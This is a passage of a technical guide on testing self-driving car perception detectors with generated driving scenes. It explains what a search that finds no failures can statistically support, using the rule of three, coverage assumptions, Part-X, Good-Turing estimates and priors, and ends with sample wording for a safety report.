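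Liu and colleagues used the converted videos to train a driving model. In simulated long-tail scenes, its collision rate fell from 58.8% to 11.1% after training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives, and to zero after they added converted long-tail videos. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 18 test scenes, so the drop from 11.1% to zero was probably two fewer collisions. For testers, the main limitation is that only the front view is real. If a motorcycle approaches from behind, the dashcam won't have recorded it, and the diffusion model is unlikely to add it in the right place.

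Incident reports describe combinations of conditions that cause failures and that few people would think of. Waymo's second recall report describes two: a closed freeway ramp whose sign the car doesn't recognise, and a gap between cones in the next lane while the car is avoiding something else. The reports are free, and those from other companies are just as useful. But they contain a few sentences instead of sensor data, and they appear only after something has gone wrong.

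Of these sources, only fleet recordings show scenes about as often as the cars will meet them, and they can include scenes nobody thought of. To find errors without labelling everything, a team can run a slower, more accurate model over the recordings and review the places where it disagrees with the detector. This won't reveal mistakes that both models make, and the recordings will still lack scenes that the fleet hasn't met.

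### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on why the failure is missing, and some causes can be fixed without a new generator. A team should start with checks that take minutes, such as looking through the rejected images and encoding and decoding a real photograph, before spending weeks on training.

| What the team finds | What to try first | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the scene among the rejected images | Loosen the filter | Review all images on which the detector fails |
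| The generator draws the scene, but in a form that is too easy for the detector | Weaken the guidance and generate more versions | Specify the difficulty, for example by placing a parked van in front of the pedestrian |
| The crucial object disappears when a real image is encoded and decoded | Use a generator with a better decoder | Use real recordings or a staged test |
| No available control describes the scene | Supply a first frame or dashcam video that shows it | Add a generator with other controls, or build the scene by hand |
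| Optimising the noise recovers the scene | Add optimisation to the search, with many starting points | Train on more examples so that the scene becomes more probable |
| Optimisation fails, but the team has a few real clips | Adapt the generator and check for copies | Add a generator with broader pretraining |
| Optimisation fails and there are no clips | Try a generator with broader pretraining | Build the scene by hand or stage it |
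| Nobody has thought of the scene | Review fleet recordings and incident reports | Sample a second generator freely, without naming hazards |

Every row except the last starts from a known failure. A team that spends its whole budget on those rows will get better at reproducing known failures but may have no way to find new ones, so it should reserve some of the budget for fleet recordings and open-ended sampling.

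If none of the remedies produces a convincing version of a dangerous scene, the team can keep the vehicle away from such scenes. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads when flood risk was higher. In May it was still developing a permanent fix.

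## State what a failed search shows

Suppose a team has widened its generator as far as its budget allows, searched again and found no detector failure. If the team sampled purely at random in this *failed search*, it can put an upper limit on how often the detector fails on the generator's scenes. Extending that limit to the road requires two more numbers, one of which is usually a guess.

### No failures in n samples

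Let f be the share of the generator's scenes on which the detector fails. The 3/q rule from earlier also works in reverse. The detector handles n independent scenes without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n, so the team can rule out any f that would make this less than 5%. The limit is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 samples without a failure, the failure rate f is below 0.003% with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this limit the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. By the same rule, after 30 operations without a complication, the complication rate could still be nearly 10%.

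The 95% refers to the method, not to this particular detector. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one search in 20 would find no failures. A team that repeats the search with new random numbers until it finds none loses this guarantee. At a true rate of 3/n, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one will find no failures, so the team has to count all its attempts together. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the probability of unseen failures that stays valid when a team checks its results before deciding whether to continue.

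The sample size n is the number of independent draws. If 100,000 frames come from 4,000 generated videos, n is closer to 4,000 and the bound is about 0.075%. The bound also covers only errors that the check can recognise, which excludes missed objects that are absent from the intended labels.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure probability is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary software, the paper suggests proving most inputs safe by symbolic reasoning and sampling only the rest. If the unproved part is a thousandth of the inputs, the team needs a thousandth as many samples. This approach is unlikely to help much with street scenes, because proofs about neural networks mostly concern small changes to individual images.

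### From the generator to the road

Some scenes are more common on the road than in the generator's output. Let w be a limit on this difference, so that a scene counts as covered if its real frequency is at most w times its generated frequency. (This w has nothing to do with the guidance scale.) Let u be the share of real scenes that are not covered. The failures on covered scenes then make up at most w × f of real scenes. Nothing is known about the detector on the uncovered ones, so the team has to assume that it fails on all of them:

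real failure rate ≤ w × f + u

Suppose the team has 100,000 clean samples and assumes that w is 20. The first term is 20 × 0.003% = 0.06%. To estimate u, the team examines 600 independent real scenes and judges that the generator covers every one. By the 3/n rule, u is at most 3/600, or 0.5%. The real failure rate is therefore at most 0.56%, or about one scene in 180. Each 3/n bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

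| Clean generated samples | Real scenes checked, all covered | w × f | u | Bound on real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 600 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 0.56% |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 0.006% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.11% |

Ten times as many generated samples would barely change the total, while ten times as many real scenes would cut it by four fifths. If the generator had failed to cover one of the 600 scenes, the limit on u would have risen to 0.79% and the total to 0.85%.

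*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses a similar sum for models of sequential decisions. It adds the error from approximating the scenarios to the risk that testing has missed something, but keeps the two terms separate so that an engineer can see which is larger.

If the 600 real scenes have labels, the team can run the detector on them directly. If it gets them all right, the 3/n rule puts the real failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. This is better than the search's bound of 0.56% with 90% confidence, and it requires neither a generator nor w. The search improves the bound only if the team can check far more scenes for coverage than it can label. With 100,000 real scenes, all covered, the bound would be 0.063%, but nobody could check that many by hand, and the automatic coverage scores described earlier aren't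 reliable enough to replace a person.

### Why w is usually a guess

To measure w, the team would need to know how common each covered scene is on the road and in the generator's output. By the 3/q rule, they would need about three million real scenes for a one-in-a-million scene, plus 60 million generated images if the generator produces it 20 times less often. w also has to hold for the worst covered scene, which may be of a kind that nobody has thought to count.

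Counting scenes by category can miss shortages within a category. A generator may produce overturned trucks as often as they occur in reality but show nearly all of them in daylight, making overturned trucks at dusk 100 times too rare. Category counts therefore give only a minimum for w. If rain at night makes up 2% of real scenes and 0.4% of generated ones, w is at least 5.

The true value of w can be much higher than 20. In the earlier example of the pedestrian behind an umbrella, strong guidance reduced that image from a quarter of the output to one in 2,188, which alone would require a w of about 547. If w is 1,000, a search that finds no failures in 100,000 samples bounds the failure rate on covered scenes at 3%, which is too loose to be very useful.

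A team could instead fix w at 20 and count every scene that exceeds it as uncovered. But then anyone who marks a real scene as covered is also judging how often the generator produces it, so the team would still be guessing, only now in 600 separate judgements.

### Why 3/n does not apply to an optimising search

The derivation multiplies n equal probabilities, which requires every scene to be drawn independently from the same distribution. An optimiser violates this requirement because it chooses each scene based on the previous results. Weissl and colleagues' loop can run 2,500 steps on a single street image. If none of them produces a failure, the detector has handled many versions of that street, but this doesn't justify an upper limit of 3/2,500 on its failure rate across all streets.

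An optimiser may be better than random sampling at finding failures, so a team may be justified in feeling more reassured when an optimiser finds none. The team can't tell how much more from the number of steps the optimiser took. It would need to know how often the optimiser finds failures that are there, for example from a trial with planted faults.

The simplest remedy is to set aside part of the budget for random samples and apply the 3/n rule to those alone. A team can also favour difficult scenes, provided it fixes the sampling distribution in advance. If that distribution never makes a scene more than c times rarer than the generator does, a run with no failures gives f ≤ c × 3/n, by the same argument as for w. Drawing half the scenes normally and half from prompts for fog gives c = 2. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* argues for this kind of compromise.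 Random tests can use nearly the whole budget on uninformative safe cases, but a safety argument must still include how likely failures are in normal operation.

An experiment in another field suggests that finding failures and certifying that they are rare require different sampling methods. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) tests claims about how neural networks work internally. Sampling that adapted to earlier results helped find failures, but it needed a median of 3,800 samples to certify a claim, while independent sampling needed 1,217.

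### Part-X

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a team can conclude when an optimising search finds no failures. Its method applies to systems whose score is positive when they meet their requirement and negative when they don't.

Part-X divides the space of inputs into boxes. In each box it runs some tests and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested points and the uncertainty of each prediction. It classifies the box as safe if even the pessimistic predictions are positive throughout the box, and as failing if even the optimistic ones are negative. Otherwise it splits the box and runs more tests, concentrating on points where it expects low scores. It also keeps sampling the classified boxes and can reclassify them. Part-X then estimates the share of the input space where the system fails, even if no test has failed.

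Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The inputs were the aircraft's starting roll, pitch and yaw, and a crash counted as a failure. At each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with random sampling.

| Starting altitude | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Estimated failing share | Upper end of 95% interval |
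|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,338.0 feet | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 per million | 12 per million |
| 2,338.4 feet | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 per million | 9.3 per million |
| 2,338.6 feet | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2.9 per million | 8.6 per million |
| 2,350 feet | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 per million | 0.048 per million |

At 2,338.4 feet, none of the 250,000 random simulations crashed, although crashes were possible. The 3/n rule would have allowed for this, since it gives an upper limit of 12 crashes per million. At 2,350 feet, Part-X's upper limit is 250 times lower. Part-X's limit is tighter because it uses the score, which measures how close each simulation came to failing. In Part-X's worst simulation, the aircraft cleared the ground by 11.6 feet, and the Gaussian processes assign a very low probability to a sudden drop between neighbouring points.

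The guarantee therefore assumes that the input space is bounded and that the score is bounded and smooth within each of several regions. It also assumes that the settings of the Gaussian processes are known, and it requires the models to pass a check on the first samples. A detector can badly violate the smoothness assumption. In the lidar test by Delecki and colleagues, removing 15 points almost reversed a vehicle's estimated heading.

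The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle. The F-16 had three, while a GAN's latent may have 512 numbers, and splitting the range of each once would give 2^512 boxes. Pedrielli and colleagues leave higher dimensions and systems with random behaviour to future work. A tester could hold the latent fixed and apply Part-X to three controls, such as rain, distance and the position of the sun, but the result would hold only for that latent. The estimate also refers to a share of the input region the tester chose, where a one-in-a-million scene may take up as much space as an ordinary one.

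### Kinds seen only once

*Fuzzing* is automated software testing with a stream of generated inputs, and its users have the same problem with clean results. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company mostly decided by experience.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a solution from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate what they have missed from the species they have caught only once. In testing, each generated input is an insect and each kind of behaviour is a species. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input is of a new kind is

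f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n inputs. To see why this works, take any one input and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new only if no other input was of its kind, and this is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs.

Suppose a team sorts 100,000 random scenes by road, weather and objects and finds 900 kinds, 40 of which appear only once. The chance that the next scene is of a new kind is then about 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. If Böhme's convention applies and a failure counts as a kind of its own, 0.04% is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next scene makes the detector fail.

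The 3/n rule gives a tighter upper limit, 0.003%, so Good-Turing doesn't improve the bound for a random search that finds no failures. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue the search. A related formula estimates the number of kinds still unseen as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here it estimates 40 unseen kinds, and another 100,000 samples should reveal about 25 of them. These figures depend on how finely the team divides scenes into kinds. They are also estimates, not confidence limits. If f₁ is zero, Good-Turing estimates the risk as zero, and a safety report should not use that figure.

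The estimates are less reliable for optimising searches than they seemed in 2018, when Böhme's first study found that they worked reasonably well even with AFL, a fuzzer that learns from its results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the standard estimates are substantially too low for such fuzzers. As an adaptive search learns, its chance of finding a given error goes up, so its early results understate what it can still find. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop the search orders of magnitude too soon.

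Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, measured both overestimates and underestimates. With independent inputs, the Good-Turing estimate was too high, partly because one new input often reaches many new pieces of code at once. With adaptive fuzzing, an estimator designed to correct the bias was at least 100 times too low, on average, for each of eight programs. Another was too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, still treat the bias as unsolved. They plan to test a proposal that estimates become reliable once the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. All this work concerns computer programs, where a tool can record which code has run, while searches over images have no equally clear list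 of kinds.

### What these estimates leave out

Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, it will never trigger the flaw, and the estimated risk can approach zero while the flaw remains. He writes that statistical guarantees hold only for detectable flaws "within the fuzzer's search space". Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues add in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that no general method can determine which parts of a program are reachable.

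A generator that never draws an overturned truck creates the same situation, and none of the three methods accounts for the truck. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only among scenes the generator draws, Part-X examines only the search region the tester defined, and Good-Turing estimates only how many kinds of scene the generator can draw but has not yet produced.

A narrow generator can look better than a broad one. Suppose one generator produces 1,000 equally common kinds of scene and another produces only 100. After 5,000 samples, about 34 of the broad generator's kinds will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that its next sample is a new kind is 0.7%. For the narrow generator, the estimate is almost certainly zero. A team that used this estimate to choose between a diffusion model and its distilled student could choose the one with less coverage.

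The same formula is more informative when a team applies it to real recordings, because it then estimates how often the fleet will meet something new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to deployed machine-learning systems and counts situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

### How far a failed search should change an engineer's mind

The bounds so far don't give the probability that a detector has a fault. For that, an engineer has to start with a *prior*, a probability assigned before the search. Let P be the prior probability of a particular fault, e the share of such faults that are expressible, and s the share of expressible faults that the search finds. If a search never reports a fault that isn't there, then after a failed search

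probability of the fault = P(1 − es) / [P(1 − es) + (1 − P)]

If a detector has a 50% chance of being faulty before the search (P), the generative model can express 70% of faults (e), and the search finds 90% of those it can express (s), then a faulty detector would pass the search 37% of the time and a sound one would always pass. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or 27%. If the model can express only 20% of faults, the probability falls only to 45%.

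| Expressible share | After a search that finds 90% of expressible faults | After a search that finds all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 23% |
| 36% | 40% | 39% |
| 20% | 45% | 44% |

The 70% is the share of known failures that the generator reproduced in the earlier example, and the 36% is that example's figure for unknown failures. The share of unknown failures may be lower if the generator and the detector trained on the same data. If it is 20%, even a perfect search that finds nothing gives the engineer little evidence about whether unknown failures exist.

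Repeating the search with the same generator doesn't help much either. A second failed search would lower the 27% to about 23%, because most of the remaining probability comes from faults that the generator can't produce. An engineer who treated the two searches as independent would calculate 12%.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. An engineer who was 90% sure of the fault should still be 77% sure after the first search. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors need particular care when an event has never occurred. Even priors meant to express no information can give conflicting answers. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean samples is about 3/n. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is about 1.9/n.

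Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious upper limit can distort later calculations. Suppose an old detector failed on 10 of 100,000 scenes and a new one on none of 3,000. A team that enters the new detector's upper limit, 0.1%, as its failure rate will conclude, without support from the data, that the new detector is ten times worse than the old one. Winkler and colleagues in effect advise engineers and doctors to be "candid" rather than "conservative" and to use the information they have.

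### Can testing ever support the absence of failures?

Many engineers would reject these calculations as a safety argument. Lee and Böhme quote Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that a clean run, however long, gives no confidence that a program is free of flaws. He also describes John Rushby's objection that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, so a test gives little evidence about the cases in between.

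Böhme replies that modern statistical estimates don't assume continuity. They treat tests as a sample, which can put an upper bound on how common failures are without showing where they are. He accepts that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but says typical programs aren't like this.

ISO 21448 needs something like Böhme's position. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard calls for statistics-based testing of the risk from unknown scenarios, and it lists random or systematic variation of scenarios among the methods. It also requires the tests as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively, which a generator with unknown gaps can't do alone. Birkemeyer and colleagues count 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. They think calculating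 that risk requires a complete model of the real world, which they consider unattainable.

The heavy-tail argument explains why a team might never get there by testing. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a self-driving car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

| | Kinds of surprise | Each kind occurs once every | After a billion test miles |
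|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 100 | 100 million miles | The car has met each kind about ten times |
| Second world | 100,000 | 100 billion miles | The car has met about 1% of the kinds |

Engineers can fix nearly everything in the first world, but in the second, fixing every surprise they have seen increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to only 1.01 million miles.

Simulation that depends on recordings can still miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine ten billion simulated miles based on 100 million recorded ones. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, and simulating more miles from them won't add it. If there are many such events, a car will keep meeting one or another of them on the road. Koopman and Wagner conclude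 that finding enough unknown hazards to reach high confidence may be too expensive to be practical.

Koopman's figures are illustrations, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. But a team can look for signs of a heavy tail in its own road data. After a billion miles in the first world, almost no kind of surprise would have appeared exactly once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is new would be 99%. The surprises in this calculation have to come from the road, because those in a generator's output can show only how heavy the generator's own tail is.

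A failed search cannot show that a detector has no failures. It can support a weaker claim, an upper limit on the failure rate, and the statistics behind that limit are sound as long as the team states the conditions. Whether the limit is useful for a car depends mostly on the share of driving situations that the generative model cannot produce. That share would be hard to reduce if the distribution of situations has a heavy tail.

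Koopman and Wagner propose releasing a vehicle when testing, sound engineering and a strong safety culture give a reasonable expectation of safety, then monitoring near misses and correcting their causes before they lead to crashes. ISO 21448 likewise requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) adds that a vehicle must be able to detect when it faces something new so that it can remain safe.

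### What a clean result can support

A clean result is most useful for a *regression check*, which tests whether a new version of the detector has become worse. The team keeps the generated scenes that the old version handled, plus those where engineers have since fixed its failures, and runs the new version on all of them. It should store the images themselves, since a change to the generator could otherwise alter the test. If the new version passes, the update hasn't broken anything in that set, regardless of w and u.

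A team can also compare two detectors on the same random scenes. If the old one fails on 12 scenes and the new one on none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good detectors would split 12 failures this unevenly only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The comparison is unfair if the scenes come from a search optimised against the old detector, because scenes selected for its weaknesses would favour almost any replacement. It is also unfair if one detector trained on images from the generator that made the scenes.

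The third use is a claim about the detector's failure rate under conditions that the team states in full, including the generator and detector versions, the prompts, the guidance, the filters, the definition of a failure and the sampling method. An optimising search supports a weaker claim, that a named method with a stated budget found no failure. Results on planted faults would help a reader judge how strong that evidence is.

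### Wording for a safety report

This version claims too much:

> We tested the detector on 100,000 AI-generated driving scenes covering all relevant weather and traffic conditions. It made no errors. Its failure rate is therefore below 0.003%, and it is safe for use on public roads.

The 0.003% is a rate among generated scenes, but the text presents it as a rate on the road. A list of prompts is not evidence that the scenes cover "all relevant" conditions. The text also doesn't define what counts as an error or mention whether there were earlier searches. A detector's results can't establish that a whole vehicle is safe.

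With invented details, a better version could read:

> We drew 100,000 scenes independently at random from generator G, version 2.1, without guidance, using the prompts and layouts in Appendix A. We counted a failure when detector D, version 5.0, missed a pedestrian or vehicle within 50 metres. People reviewed all 212 apparent failures and attributed each one to a drawing error (images in Appendix B). For scenes drawn in this way, the failure rate is therefore below 0.003% (95% confidence). We ran no other search on this version. We also examined 600 independent real scenes from the intended operating area and judged that the generator covers all of them, so the share of scenes there that it does not cover is below 0.5% (95% confidence). If we assume that no covered scene is more than 20 times rarer in the generator's output than on the road, the failure rate on the road is below 0.56% (90%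 joint confidence). The generator reproduced 21 of 30 known failures of an earlier detector. The other nine involved overturned vehicles, mobility scooters and flooded roads at night, so this search provides no evidence about such scenes. Appendix C describes the track tests and operating restrictions that address them.

The text should mention the 212 rejected images because they could change the result. If reviewers wrongly dismissed just one real failure, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A reader who doubts the factor of 20 can use 200 instead, which gives a limit of 1.1%. The figures apply only to version 5.0, so the team has to repeat the search after retraining the detector.
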